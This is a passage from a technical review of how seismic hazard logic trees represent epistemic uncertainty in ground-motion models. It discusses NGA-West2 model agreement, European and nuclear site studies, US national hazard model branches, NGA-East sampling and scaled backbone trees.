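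Bommer warns that adding more models to offset convergence among existing ones can instead make the distribution more sharply peaked. Many models come from common databases, so the added models can cluster around the same value.

The calculation also shows how conferring can improve every model slightly yet make the suite understate the uncertainty by far more. In the case with ρ = 0.8, each model's error consists of a common part with a standard deviation of 0.36 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the developers meet and halve the individual part, the visible spread falls from 0.16 to 0.08, but the typical error of the average only falls from 0.37 to 0.36.

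A suite can also be too wide. Five independent models would have a visible spread of 0.36 around an average that is typically wrong by only 0.18, because their errors partly cancel. The expected values of V and ē² always add up to τ², and they are equal when ρ = (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.375 for five models and approaches 0.5 as n grows. The suite is too narrow when ρ is above that value and too wide when it is below.

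An analyst cannot determine ρ from the predictions alone. Five independent models with a τ of 0.18 would also show a spread of 0.16, but their average would typically be wrong by only 0.08. To distinguish this case from the one with ρ = 0.8, the analyst needs recordings that can show where the true median lies, or knowledge of how the developers built the models. A single value of ρ is also a simplification, because models may share almost all their error for a magnitude 7.5 earthquake at 5 km and much less for a magnitude 5 earthquake at 40 km.

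### How closely the NGA-West2 models agree

If the spread of a suite measured lack of knowledge, it would widen steadily as recordings became scarcer. The spread of the NGA-West2 models follows this pattern only in part. Gregor and colleagues, who included developers of all five models, compared the median predictions for a vertical strike-slip fault. On rock, the peak ground accelerations agreed to within a factor of about 1.5 at magnitudes 5, 6 and 7, but at magnitude 8 they differed by a factor of 2 or more close to the fault.

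Over a wider set of cases, Gregor and colleagues report that the models differ by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for magnitudes 5 to 7 at distances of 10 to 100 km. This grows to 2 or 3 above magnitude 8, both within 10 km and beyond 100 to 200 km. The spread widens where the developers had to extrapolate furthest. It hardly changes between magnitudes 5 and 7, however, although large earthquakes are much rarer and much of the growth in the database came from magnitudes 3 to 5.5.

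Douglas and colleagues note that predictions from a broader range of published models scatter more at around magnitude 5 than at around 6.5. Smaller earthquakes are far more common, so the number of earthquakes available for study cannot by itself explain this pattern.

Five predictions spaced evenly over a factor of 1.5 have a σμ of about 0.14. Adding an independent statistical error of 0.1 would increase this to 0.17, so sampling error within the well-recorded range adds only modestly to the uncertainty. If the real uncertainty is much larger than that, most of the difference must come from other causes, such as shared assumptions or differences between regions.

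Bommer considers the NGA-West2 range incomplete even for California, and expects places with fewer data to need a still wider range. This agrees with the conclusions of the developers and the US hazard mappers, but it is an expert judgement, and some evidence from large earthquakes suggests otherwise. Douglas and Boore gathered as many peak accelerations as they could from large shallow earthquakes, including data that developers would normally leave out, and compared them with recent models. Douglas takes their results to suggest that predictions above magnitude 7 are more robust than one would expect from so few earthquakes.

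### The 2013 European model and site studies

Douglas estimated the ground-motion uncertainty in the 2013 European Seismic Hazard Model, which the SHARE project produced using its logic tree, and in several studies of individual nuclear sites. The calculation again applies Toro's formula in reverse. The results below are for peak ground acceleration, or its near-equivalent at Thyspunt, at a return period of 475 years.

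| Site | Study | Implied σμ |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul, Turkey | 2013 European model | 0.13 |
| Mühleberg, Switzerland | 2013 European model | 0.18 |
| Edinburgh, UK | 2013 European model | 0.23 |
| Berlin, Germany | 2013 European model | 0.34 |
| Mühleberg, Switzerland | PEGASOS site study | 0.41 |
| Yucca Mountain, USA | Site study | 0.45 |
| Bruce, Canada | Site study | 0.49 |
| Thyspunt, South Africa | Site study | 0.51 |

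Mühleberg is the most useful case because both kinds of study covered it, so the difference cannot come from geography. PEGASOS, a three-year reassessment of the hazard at four Swiss nuclear plants, implies a σμ more than twice as large as the European model does. At a return period of 475 years, this corresponds to mean shaking about 20% above the median in PEGASOS and about 3% above it in the European model. Douglas and colleagues reason that the difference should run the other way, because a study covering a whole continent should be less certain about any one place than a study devoted to it.

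The estimates assume that all the uncertainty in the hazard comes from the ground-motion model. Uncertainty about where and how often earthquakes occur also pushes the mean away from the median, so the ground-motion branches probably had less spread than the table implies. The European model's ground-motion tree would then be even narrower. But source uncertainty also weakens the comparison. The site teams could examine individual faults in more detail and may have included more uncertainty about earthquake sources, which could explain some of the gap at Mühleberg.

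The site studies also did not all use published models unchanged. At Thyspunt, the team scaled three published models to allow for uncertainty in the stress parameter, the source property that controls how much high-frequency shaking an earthquake radiates. The site studies served critical facilities, which need reliable results for much rarer shaking. The table therefore compares whole studies with different budgets and purposes, so a difference in σμ does not isolate the effect of using published models.

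Douglas acknowledges that the mismatch could mean the site studies are too wide. But the European values for Istanbul and Mühleberg look too low because they fall below 0.23, the scatter among published models for well-studied areas. A tree built from published models thus had less spread than the published literature as a whole.

Berlin's higher value probably reflects the SHARE group's mix of active-region and shield models for stable continental crust. Douglas and colleagues think this mix accounts for much of the European model's wider uncertainty there, so the spread depended on which models the group chose.

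Large-area studies do not always have low uncertainty. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas describe a 2024 comparison of five studies of Beznau, another Swiss nuclear plant, in which two national studies and one regional study had about as much uncertainty as the two most elaborate site studies. They also found, among their thirty site studies, that a more formal expert process made little difference to the amount of uncertainty. The low values in the 2013 model do not show that every continental or national tree has the same problem.

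### A model overtaken by new recordings

Waiting for more data can also reveal hidden error. In 1987, Sabetta and Pugliese published a ground-motion model for Italy based on 95 peak accelerations from 17 earthquakes. Bindi and others (2009) fitted an equation of the same form to 235 peak accelerations from 27 earthquakes between 1972 and 2002, so the change in predictions came from the data.

Relative to the new fit, the 1987 model overpredicted the median by less than 5% for magnitude 4.5 at short distances and by more than 50% (0.41 in natural logarithms) for magnitude 7 at around 100 km. An analyst in the late 1980s could not have guessed the size of that change from the published equation, but could have anticipated it from the statistical error, had that been available. Douglas lists this model among those whose standard error approaches 0.3 at the edges of their range, so a change of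 0.41 is less than one and a half standard errors.

The Italian example shows how far one model's best estimate can move, but it doesn't test a suite, because other models available in 1987 might have bracketed the later estimate. The update is also uncertain, since it rests on only 27 earthquakes. The example still shows why a tree needs to allow for statistical error at large magnitudes. Douglas argues that hazard results should be stable over time, meaning that the fractiles of an old study and a new one should broadly overlap. A tree that used only the 1987 equation, with no allowance for error, would have failed that test for large, distant earthquakes.

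### Tests in which the spread was wide enough

Douglas also tested a suite directly, with a more favourable result, by examining how a logic tree from 1981 would have performed over the next thirty years. Analysts did not yet use logic trees, but a Californian study following today's practice would probably have included three models that were recent in 1981, by Trifunac, by Campbell, and by Joyner and Boore. Douglas gave each a weight of one-third and compared their predictions of peak ground acceleration with NGA-West2 recordings of earthquakes from 1981 to 2011.

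Douglas sorted the recordings into 100 bins, using ten magnitude ranges between 3 and 8 and ten distance ranges out to 300 km. For each bin, Douglas calculated the observed median and its 90% confidence interval, then compared the tree's highest prediction with the top of the interval and its lowest with the bottom. The highest predictions were about right, but the lowest were somewhat too low, so the tree had slightly more spread than it needed on that side. The observed medians also lay among the three models on a map that placed similar sets of predictions close together.

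The predictions of three simple equations, no longer considered state of the art, bracketed the average shaking in three decades of later earthquakes. This is evidence in favour of suites, and Douglas wonders whether more elaborate models and logic trees are needed.

But the standard the tree met was not demanding. For large earthquakes, the standard error of the observed median was between 0.10 and 0.15, so the ends of the confidence interval were only a factor of about 1.18 to 1.28 above and below the median. Three equally weighted branches, at the median and the two ends of the interval, have a σμ of 0.13 to 0.20. The European model's spread at Mühleberg would meet this standard.

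The confidence interval is also an awkward target because it shrinks as recordings accumulate. With unlimited data it would vanish, and any tree would look too wide. A better requirement is that later observations fall within a 1981 tree's range about as often as its weights imply. The three-model tree did well by this standard, but the bins are not 100 independent trials, because the same models and often the same earthquakes contribute to many of them.

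Douglas lists several other limits of the test. It covered only peak acceleration, and the old models treated ground conditions crudely or not at all. It relied on the assumption that thirty years of data were enough to fix the medians, though a few unusual large earthquakes could still change them. Above all, it pooled recordings from different regions as if the median shaking were the same everywhere. The test therefore leaves out the uncertainty that matters most to an analyst borrowing models for a region with few recordings. Douglas sees no way to run it for such a region without making the same assumption.

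It is also a test of three models that predate coordinated projects. Their developers did not share a database of thousands of recordings or attend a long series of joint workshops. If their errors were less correlated than those of recent models, the tree could have had enough spread in 1981 even though a tree of five NGA-West2 models does not have enough now.

The idea for the test came from an earlier comparison, in which Douglas (2010) plotted the median accelerations from dozens of published models for a few earthquake scenarios. The medians scattered more widely than the confidence limits on the average shaking observed in similar earthquakes. In *Assessing the epistemic uncertainty of ground motion predictions*, also from 2010, Douglas found no general sign that predictions were converging over time. The exception was moderate earthquakes in western North America, for which models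 had agreed closely since the 1980s. The range of predictions across the published literature is therefore not too narrow, at least for scenarios with enough recordings to make the comparison.

A logic tree contains only a small selection from that literature, though. The dozens of published models include old equations, equations based on small datasets, and equations for regions where the ground shakes differently. The usual selection criteria remove superseded and poorly constrained models, so those that remain tend to be recent and based on the largest databases. Removing a poor model improves the average quality of the suite, but it may also remove a prediction that no other model in the suite provides. The scatter of the full collection is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because some of it comes from mistakes or from regions unlike the target.

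Like the 1981 test, the comparison with observed averages works only where recordings are plentiful. Dozens of models that scatter too widely for a well-recorded earthquake may still scatter too little for a magnitude 7.5 earthquake beside the site.

### When a suite is likely to be wide enough

A suite is most likely to have adequate spread in an active region with many recordings, for the magnitudes and distances that those recordings cover. The errors its models share are small in that range because the data constrain every model. The models also share fewer errors when they come from different datasets and methods, and when analysts choose them to represent competing ideas about the region. A suite is most likely to understate the uncertainty when all its models come from one project and the hazard depends on earthquakes that are scarce in the project's database, or on a region the database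 does not cover.

The study for Sizewell C, a new nuclear plant in England, shows how to build a suite with this in mind. *Methods for assessing the epistemic uncertainty captured in ground-motion models* (Aldama-Bustos, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team reduced eleven candidate models to five. They could not settle the choice with local recordings, which came mostly from earthquakes below magnitude 5.3 at distances of more than 100 km, so they made sure that the remaining models covered a wide enough range of predictions. They kept Chiou and Youngs' NGA-West2 model, two other models fitted to recordings, a simulation-based model for the UK, and a model for central and eastern North America.

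These models have much less in common than the five from NGA-West2. Their curves could still cross, and the project's reviewers asked about "pinching", in which the range of predictions becomes too narrow at some combination of magnitude, distance and period. The team checked for pinching by plotting the percentiles of its logic tree. Diversity among the models makes a narrow spread less likely, but it does not determine how wide the spread is.

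For trees that cover large areas, Douglas recommends calculating σμ for the few earthquake scenarios that dominate the hazard and comparing it with the values from site studies. A much lower value needs careful justification. The tree should also usually have more spread in stable regions than in active ones. Such comparisons can identify a tree as narrow as the European model's at Istanbul, but Aldama-Bustos and Douglas warn against anchoring on earlier studies. If the models in those studies shared an error that σμ did not account for, a new tree with the same σμ will not account for it either.

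## Adding branches to a set of published models

An analyst who thinks that a suite has too little spread can keep the published models and add branches around them. Deciding how much spread to add is difficult because close agreement among the models is what made the tree too narrow. The US national hazard model bases the amount on a judgement about the least-recorded earthquakes. Al Atik and Youngs calculate it from the regression behind each model. NGA-East, a project for central and eastern North America, took it largely from the scatter among its initial models.

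### Higher and lower copies in the US national model

The US Geological Survey (USGS) produces the national hazard model on which American building codes rely. For shallow earthquakes in the western states, the 2008 version used three NGA models and the 2014 version used all five from NGA-West2. Both versions also included a higher and a lower copy of each model, so the five models of 2014 became fifteen branches. The copies multiply and divide the original prediction by

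exp[0.4 √(n/N)]

Douglas explains that the USGS sorted the earthquakes behind each model into nine bins by magnitude (5–6, 6–7 and above 7) and distance (less than 10 km, 10–30 km and more than 30 km). N is the number of earthquakes in the bin that applies to the prediction, and n is the number in the reference bin, which covers magnitudes above 7 within 10 km. In the reference bin the factor is exp(0.4), or 1.49, so the high copy predicts about 50% more shaking than the original and the low copy predicts a third less. A bin with four times as many earthquakes has a factor of exp(0.2), or 1.22.

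The USGS did not explain the square root, but Douglas thinks it probably comes from the standard error of a mean, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Douglas also finds it reasonable to count earthquakes instead of recordings, because the number of earthquakes usually limits how well the average is known.

How much the copies add to σμ depends on their weights. The 2018 and 2023 versions of the national model give the original a weight of 0.63 and each copy a weight of 0.185. Shifting one copy up and the other down by δ in natural logarithms adds 2 × 0.185 × δ² to the variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.61δ. The table applies these weights to a suite with a σμ of 0.14, the value for five predictions spaced evenly over a factor of 1.5.

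| Earthquakes in bin, relative to reference bin (illustrative) | Factor for high copy | σμ added by copies | Total σμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 1.14 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

For a hazard curve with a slope of 3, Toro's formula gives a mean design shaking 3% above the median when σμ is 0.14 and 13% above when σμ is 0.28. Because the USGS publishes mean hazard curves, this increase is the only effect of the added branches that most users see.

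The copies also prevent pinching. In the earlier invented tree with two models, adding copies 0.2 above and below each model would raise σμ at 30 km from zero to 0.12.

However, within a bin each copy has the same shape as the original. If all five models level off too early as magnitude increases, so do all fifteen branches. The high copies may then be about right at magnitude 8 and too high at magnitude 7. The copies are also symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so adding them does not move the centre of the tree. Boore and colleagues warn that models from another region will rarely have the right centre. A symmetric addition can only widen the range to allow for that error.

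### Is 50% the right starting point?

Douglas's main criticism is that the 50% uncertainty in the reference bin seems arbitrary. The formula uses only the ratio of n to N, so a model built on one large earthquake gets the same 50% as a model built on hundreds. Douglas would prefer a starting value that shrinks as recordings accumulate, set by a rule that analysts could also use for other models and regions.

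The allowance the copies add to σμ in the reference bin, 0.24, is about the standard error of an average over only two large earthquakes, if the average strength of shaking again varies between such earthquakes with a standard deviation of 0.35. For a model with more than two large earthquakes, the allowance exceeds the sampling error from this variation.

A larger allowance is defensible because the copies also have to cover errors from shared assumptions, which don't depend on sample size. But the formula shrinks the whole allowance as N grows, as if all of it were sampling error. In a bin with nine times as many earthquakes, it leaves only 0.08 to cover all the errors the models share. The formula may therefore add too little for well-recorded earthquakes and too much for large, close ones. Douglas and Boore's results for earthquakes above magnitude 7 give some support to the idea that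 it adds too much for large, close earthquakes.

In practice, the method is simpler than the formula implies. OpenQuake, an open-source program for hazard calculations, applies the 2014 adjustment as an average value for each bin, so every NGA-West2 model gets the same shift.

### The 2023 national model

The 2023 version still has the three branches per model. The USGS had asked an advisory panel whether to change them. In *Panel Review of Ground Motion Characterization Model in 2023 NSHM*, Stewart, Abrahamson and colleagues (2023) recommended keeping the current approach because improving it would take a lot of work. They pointed out that the branch weights suit a lognormal distribution, but the USGS's value for the uncertainty is not the standard deviation of one. They would have preferred to use Al Atik and Youngs' estimate as a minimum. In a 2026 revision, the USGS changed how the model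 represents ground-motion uncertainty where its eastern and western models are combined.

The panel also dealt with an error in the branches for subduction earthquakes. Two of the newer subduction models included their own estimates of σμ, and the USGS had placed copies of each model one standard deviation above and below the median, with the usual weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. Those three branches have 0.37 times the intended variance, so a published σμ of 0.30 became 0.18 in the tree. The USGS proposed moving the copies out to 1.645 standard deviations, the 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution, and the panel agreed. This change gives the three branches almost exactly the intended variance, because 0.37 × 1.645² ≈ 1.

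For Cascadia, the subduction zone off the Pacific Northwest, the USGS also widened the tree by keeping two older models alongside the new ones. The panel suggested dropping Zhao and others' 2006 model because it was out of date and relied on Japanese data. Newer work had shown that Japan differs from Cascadia in features such as how quickly shaking weakens with distance. The panel preferred to replace the other, a 2009 model based on simulations, with a new model scaled to match more recent simulations of magnitude 9 earthquakes. For one candidate, this meant raising predictions at periods above 1 second by 0.2 natural log units, or 22%. If the USGS could not make this replacement, the panel thought the 2009 model was worth keeping for the uncertainty it added.

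An old model adds an arbitrary amount of spread. The panel compared the 2009 model with the same candidate. At periods of 1 to 2 seconds, it found that the two differed by about as much as the simulations and the candidate did, but at longer periods they differed by much more. Nothing suggests that knowledge of the shaking worsens with period in the same way.

### The statistical error of each median

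Al Atik and Youngs base their additional branches on the statistical error of each model's median. Along with the coefficients, a regression estimates how uncertain they are and how their errors are related. If C is the covariance matrix of the coefficients and x lists the terms that they multiply, such as magnitude and the logarithm of distance, the variance of the predicted median is

s² = xᵀCx

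For an equation that is not linear in its coefficients, x contains the derivatives of the prediction with respect to each coefficient.

Al Atik and Youngs turned such estimates for the NGA-West2 models into a simple rule, in which the uncertainty depends on magnitude, type of faulting and period, but not on distance. They represent this uncertainty with three branches per model, which approximate a normal distribution, and they call the uncertainty a minimum.

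A simplified example shows why this error is usually small. Suppose the logarithm of shaking increases in a straight line with magnitude, and an analyst fits the line to N earthquakes whose magnitudes have mean m̄ and standard deviation d. If the average strength of shaking varies between earthquakes with a standard deviation of τ, and each has enough recordings to fix its own average, then

s² = (τ²/N) [1 + (m − m̄)²/d²]

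With 300 earthquakes, a mean magnitude of 5, a d of 1 and a τ of 0.35, s is 0.02 at magnitude 5 and only 0.05 at magnitude 7.5. Hardly any of those earthquakes need to be large, because the straight line lets hundreds of small ones determine the prediction for a large one.

If the true relationship bends at magnitude 6.5, the straight line's prediction at 7.5 could be wrong by far more than 0.05, and the formula would not show it. An analyst who distrusted the straight line could estimate the shaking near magnitude 7.5 from large earthquakes alone. With 15 of them, the standard error would be 0.09. The statistical error from the same data therefore depends on how much the analyst trusts the equation.

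Different teams choose different equations, select different recordings and correct them differently. Those choices contribute to the differences between models but not to the statistical error of any one model. Douglas accordingly reports that the statistical error is generally smaller than both the model-to-model differences and the addition in the US national model. A typical statistical error raises σμ only from 0.14 to 0.17, whereas the US copies raise it to 0.28 in the reference bin.

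The width in Al Atik and Youngs' method comes from data, which answers Douglas's objection to the 50%. The method suits the NGA-West2 models, whose developers shared most of their recordings. For models from separate datasets, it would count some of the sampling error twice, because that error already contributes to the differences between the models. The method leaves out errors from shared assumptions and from using a model outside the regions that supplied its data.

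### From a list of models to a continuous distribution

Adding copies of each model widens a tree without filling the gaps between the models. Those gaps were conspicuous in central and eastern North America, which has few recordings of moderate or large earthquakes. *Documentation for the 2014 Update of the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps* (Petersen, Moschetti and colleagues, 2014) describes the nine models the USGS used there. In five of them, the amplitude of spreading waves fell as 1/R, where R is distance, and in two it fell as 1/R^1.3 for roughly the first 70 km. If two models, one of each type, agree at 10 km, this difference alone separates them by a factor of 1.8 at 70 km.

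There were too few large earthquakes to settle the question, so the USGS included both rates. It kept a 2005 model alongside its 2011 update because the two differed on this point. Individual models gave design shaking from less than half to about twice that of the weighted combination. Although the results varied widely, the true rate could easily lie between 1 and 1.3, and none of the seven models had a rate in that range.

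NGA-East used its published models, called seeds, to build a continuous distribution of possible models. *NGA-East Ground-Motion Characterization model part I* (2021) summarizes the project. The final set has 17 models of median shaking on very hard rock, at periods from 0.01 to 10 seconds.

Analysts first calculate the logarithm of median shaking that each seed predicts for every combination of magnitude and distance on a grid. This turns each seed into a list of numbers, regardless of the form of its equation. The analysts then fit a multivariate normal distribution to these lists, with a mean and standard deviation for each combination and a correlation for each pair of combinations. The correlations are needed because a model that predicts unusually strong shaking at 20 km almost always does so at 25 km too. Without them, the predictions of a model drawn from the distribution would jump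 up and down with distance.

The analysts then draw thousands of new models from the distribution. Many fall between the seeds and some fall outside them. Running a hazard calculation with thousands of models would be slow and mostly repetitive, so they next select a few that represent the rest.

### Choosing 17 models from a map

A Sammon's map is a flat picture in which each point is a model and the distance between two points shows how much their predictions differ. The difference can be, for example, the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of their predictions over the whole grid. If dᵢⱼ is this difference for models i and j, and Dᵢⱼ is the distance between their points on the map, a computer moves the points around to minimise

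E = (1/Σdᵢⱼ) Σ (dᵢⱼ − Dᵢⱼ)²/dᵢⱼ

where both sums run over all pairs of models. Dividing each squared error by dᵢⱼ gives more importance to getting small differences right.

The invented models A and B from the earlier example have a root-mean-square difference of 0.47 over the distances of 10, 30 and 100 km. A copy of A with every prediction raised by 0.2 in natural logarithms lies 0.20 from A and 0.50 from B, so the three points form almost a right-angled triangle on the map. Moving from A to its copy changes the overall level of shaking, and moving from A to B mainly changes how fast shaking weakens with distance. If a tree contained only scaled copies of A, its models would all lie on a single line, and B would lie off that line.

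NGA-East divided the part of the map occupied by the sampled models into 17 cells and used one model to represent each. A cell's weight depends first on the share of the distribution inside it, and comparisons with recordings can then raise or lower it. The cells ensure that the outer parts of the map are represented, with suitably low weights, whereas 17 models drawn at random would mostly come from the crowded middle.

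Dividing the map into cells partly solves the problem of what a weight means. The cells do not overlap and together cover the sampled area, so each weight is the probability that the true median shaking resembles the predictions in one cell. That is easier to defend than a probability assigned to a named equation. The probability is still conditional on the fitted distribution, because a true median far outside the sampled area has no cell.

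The flat map also loses information, because two dimensions cannot exactly preserve all the ways models can differ, such as in their magnitude scaling and their behaviour close to the fault. Two models that share a cell may therefore predict different ground motions for an earthquake that matters at a particular site.

Analysts also use Sammon's maps to inspect a tree. For Sizewell C, Aldama-Bustos and colleagues plotted the chosen and excluded models together to see whether the chosen ones still covered the spread. In a talk on the USGS's hazard model for Puerto Rico, Aagaard, Smith and colleagues (2024) said that future work would probably use the maps to make the weighting more quantitative.

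### What sets the width

The width of the fitted distribution comes from the seeds, so drawing more models from it adds no knowledge about the ground. If the seeds were like the earlier invented models whose errors had a correlation of 0.8, the fitted standard deviation would be about 0.18 whether the analyst sampled a hundred models or a million. The average of five seeds, however, would typically be wrong by 0.37.

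Sampling extends the tree's range beyond the most extreme published model. In the same example, the highest of five seeds would lie about 0.21 above their centre on average, while the 95th percentile of the fitted distribution is 0.29 above it. But the extra range comes from assuming a normal distribution, and the seeds still determine the centre.

If analysts think the seeds agree too closely, they can enlarge the fitted standard deviation, but they have to judge by how much, as the USGS did when it chose 50%. They also have to decide which seeds to include and how to weight near-duplicates. Two nearly identical seeds may end up in the same cell, but they will already have shifted the mean towards their predictions and reduced the variance.

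The method therefore works best with seeds based on different ideas, which gave eastern North America some advantage. Recordings there were scarce, so modellers had used several kinds of simulation and different ways of adjusting western models. The same procedure applied to the five NGA-West2 models would fill the gaps between them and reproduce their narrow spread.

An earlier study for the southwestern United States used a related method. GeoPentech's *Southwestern United States Ground Motion Characterization SSHAC Level 3 Project Plan* (2014) names the clients as the operators of two nuclear plants, Palo Verde in Arizona and Diablo Canyon in California. The study fitted the same form of equation to each starting model's predictions, so that the fitted models differed only in their coefficients. It then sampled new sets of coefficients, each of which gave a smooth equation. NGA-East sampled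 the predictions themselves, which avoids forcing every starting model into one form but produces tables instead of equations. In both approaches, the centre and most of the width of the resulting range of predictions depend on the starting models.

### When the seeds are wrong together

In its 2018 update, the USGS adopted 31 new models for the central and eastern states, consisting of the 17 NGA-East models and 14 updated seed models (*The 2018 update of the US National Seismic Hazard Model*, 2021). The seed models therefore influenced the calculated hazard both directly and through the NGA-East models sampled from them.

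Stewart and colleagues describe work by two groups who later compared these predictions with recordings. The NGA-East models, combined with the national model's corrections for local ground conditions, predicted too much shaking at short periods and too little at long ones. The trends were similar in different parts of the region, though the size of the short-period bias varied. Resampling could not have revealed such an error, because the new models are centred on the old ones.

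Some of the bias may come from the corrections for ground conditions rather than the seeds. Also, most of the recordings come from small earthquakes, and a correction that is right for magnitude 4 may be wrong for magnitude 7.

The USGS proposed weighting corrected and uncorrected predictions equally, and the panel agreed but thought the corrected ones could get more weight. If the correction is δ in natural logarithms, equal weights move the centre of the tree by δ/2 and add a standard deviation of δ/2. *The 2023 US National Seismic Hazard Model* (Moschetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adjustments to the eastern models had widespread effects on the calculated hazard.

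## Scaling one model up and down

An analyst can also choose the spread of predictions directly instead of taking it from a set of published models. In a scaled backbone tree, the analyst picks one central model, multiplies its predictions by factors above and below 1, and gives each scaled copy a weight.

Suppose the analyst wants a σμ of 0.40. Miller and Rice (1983) showed how to replace a normal distribution with a few weighted points. Their three-point version gives the centre a weight of two-thirds and the points 1.732 standard deviations above and below it a weight of one-sixth each. Since exp(1.732 × 0.40) = 2.0, the outer branches predict twice and half the central model's shaking. The tree's σμ is √(2 × 1/6 × 0.693²) = 0.40 at every magnitude, distance and period, so the branches cannot converge.

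The choice of factor has a large effect on the hazard. With a factor of two and a hazard curve with a slope of 3, the high branch gives eight times the central branch's rate of exceedance, so it contributes about two-thirds of the mean hazard with only one-sixth of the weight. Building such a tree takes minutes, and most of the work is justifying the factor.

### The case for scaling

Weatherill, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling seismic ground motion and its uncertainty in different tectonic contexts*, list the main objections to suites and trace them to several papers, including Bommer's from 2012 and one by Atkinson, Bommer and Abrahamson from 2014. Regions with few recordings tend to have few models, so a suite can have the least spread where analysts know the least. For example, the SHARE tree had four models for active crust, where recordings are plentiful, and two for the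 Baltic shield, where there are hardly any. Published models also use different variables for earthquakes and sites, and models fitted to overlapping data tend to agree too closely.

*Innovations in Ground Motion Characterisation for the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model* (Weatherill, Kotha and colleagues, 2020) raises a more basic objection. With a suite, the analyst ends up asking which models happen to be available instead of how the ground might move. With a backbone, the analyst sets the branches according to how energetic the region's earthquakes might be and how quickly their waves might weaken.

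Douglas adds that scaled branches are explicitly mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. They are mutually exclusive because the median shaking cannot equal both the central prediction and twice that prediction, so each weight can stand for the probability of a range of shaking levels. But scaling does not make them exhaustive. Factors of a half and two leave out the possibility that shaking in a region is three times the central prediction, and every copy keeps the central model's shape, so other shapes are left out too.

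The stronger argument for scaling a single model is transparency, because anyone can see that the tree allows for a factor of two and can dispute that number. The spread of a suite is visible only after somebody plots the models' predictions.

### Canada's lower, central and upper models

Atkinson and Adams used scaling for the hazard maps behind Canada's 2015 building code, and Douglas describes how they set the range between the lower and upper models. For shallow earthquakes in western Canada, they compared the 2008 NGA models at the magnitudes and distances that matter most there, and examined averages of recorded shaking. They chose Boore and Atkinson's model as the central one, then added a lower and an upper model to cover the range of the published medians. Their offsets from the central model depend weakly on distance and lie between 0.23 and 0.69 in natural logarithms, so the upper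 model predicts between 1.26 and 2 times as much shaking as the central one.

The Canadian tree has the form of a backbone, but its width comes from the suite of NGA models, so it leaves out any error those models share.

In eastern Canada, the same procedure gave a narrower range than in the west at some magnitudes and distances, although the east has far fewer recordings of strong shaking. Atkinson and Adams treated the western range as a minimum for the whole country and added uncertainty in the east by moving two branches outwards. With a suite, they would have had to find another published model whose predictions were higher or lower by the right amount.

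Garcia-Fernandez, Gehl and colleagues (2017), in *Pan-European Representative GMPE Model*, relied even more heavily on published models, computing both the centre and the width from them. They started with four European models and used two of them twice, for different types of faulting. At each magnitude and distance, their central branch is the geometric mean of the six predictions, and the outer branches lie one standard deviation above and below it. To reduce pinching, they smoothed the standard deviation across distances, giving half the weight to the value at each distance and a quarter to the value at each neighbouring distance. In the earlier invented example, where models A and B cross at 30 km, this smoothing would raise the spread there from zero to 0.14.

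Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues see an advantage in not having to assign weights to the published models, but treating the six predictions equally is also a choice of weights, and all four models came from the same database. With outer branches at one standard deviation, the branch weights they suggest (0.274, 0.452 and 0.274) give a σμ of only 0.74 times the original standard deviation, so the three-branch tree is narrower than the six predictions it replaces.

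### Douglas's tree for Europe

Douglas wanted the width to come from differences between regions rather than differences between models. The idea came from work on earthquakes caused by people, for example by pumping water underground for geothermal energy. Nobody knows before such a project starts how strongly its earthquakes will shake the ground, so Douglas and others proposed starting with 36 models that cover the plausible possibilities and changing their weights as recordings arrive. Edwards and Douglas then tested this on recordings that had not been used to develop the models, from a geothermal site in Australia's Cooper Basin, and found that it worked.

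The 2018 European tree applies the same approach to natural earthquakes. Its backbone is a 2016 model by Kotha and others, which has separate versions for Italy, Turkey and other areas. The versions differ in anelastic attenuation, the loss of wave energy in the rock along the path. The table shows the branches for peak ground acceleration.

| Source of uncertainty | Branches | Weights |
|---|---|---|
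| Anelastic attenuation | Versions for Italy, Turkey and other areas | 1/3 each |
| Stress parameter | Backbone × 0.6, × 1.2 and × 2.5 | 0.185, 0.63, 0.185 |
| Statistical error of the median | Lower, middle and upper | Approximate a normal distribution |

Taking one branch from each row gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 models. Douglas used Al Atik and Youngs' rule for the statistical error, but swapped the values it gives for two types of faulting to suit the European data.

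The stress-parameter factors are exp(−0.5), exp(0.2) and exp(0.9). They are evenly spaced around 0.2 in natural logarithms, so the centre of the tree is 22% above the backbone's prediction. The outer branches lie 0.7 from the centre, which gives a variance of 2 × 0.185 × 0.7² = 0.181 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

The σμ of the whole tree is about 0.45 close to the earthquake, so the stress parameter accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the variance there. Beyond about 70 km, the three attenuation models diverge and the spread increases. For spectral acceleration at 1 second, σμ rises from 0.39 at short distances to 0.66 at 300 km. Douglas found it somewhat reassuring that the overall level resembles that of the site studies.

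### Using recorded countries to set the factors

Douglas chose the stress-parameter factors by comparing average shaking in Italy, Turkey and Greece, which all have many recordings. The comparison covered magnitudes 5 to 6 at distances of 20 to 60 km, where ground-motion models are most reliable and anelastic attenuation has little influence. A consistent difference between countries should therefore come mainly from the stress parameter.

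For each country, Douglas averaged the difference between the recorded shaking and the shaking predicted by a generic version of the backbone. As a check, Douglas made the same comparison with regional models for Turkey, Italy, Greece, Iran, and central and eastern North America, the last included in case a European region behaves like the stable interior of a continent. Factors of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.5 roughly cover the resulting averages.

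These eight averages, three from recordings and five from models, describe only five regions. A standard deviation estimated from five independent values has a standard error of about 35%, so the real variation between regions could easily be 0.3 or 0.6 instead of 0.43. Under Toro's formula, with a hazard curve slope of 3, the mean design shaking is 14% above the median if the variation is 0.3 and 72% above it if the variation is 0.6.

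Douglas also had to apply the factors far outside the range they were derived from. Changing the stress parameter has little effect on how shaking grows with magnitude, which gives some support for using the same factors at all magnitudes. There were too few recordings within 10 km of the fault to compare regions. Douglas assumed for convenience that three attenuation models represent all of Europe and the Middle East, but considers this probably untrue. The tree also leaves out waves that reflect off the base of the crust, which can strongly affect shaking more than 50 km away.

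### What local recordings change

The default weights on the 27 branches are for a region with no recordings. Where recordings exist, Douglas uses them to reweight the nine combinations of attenuation and stress parameter. The statistical branches keep their weights because local recordings don't remove the backbone's own statistical error.

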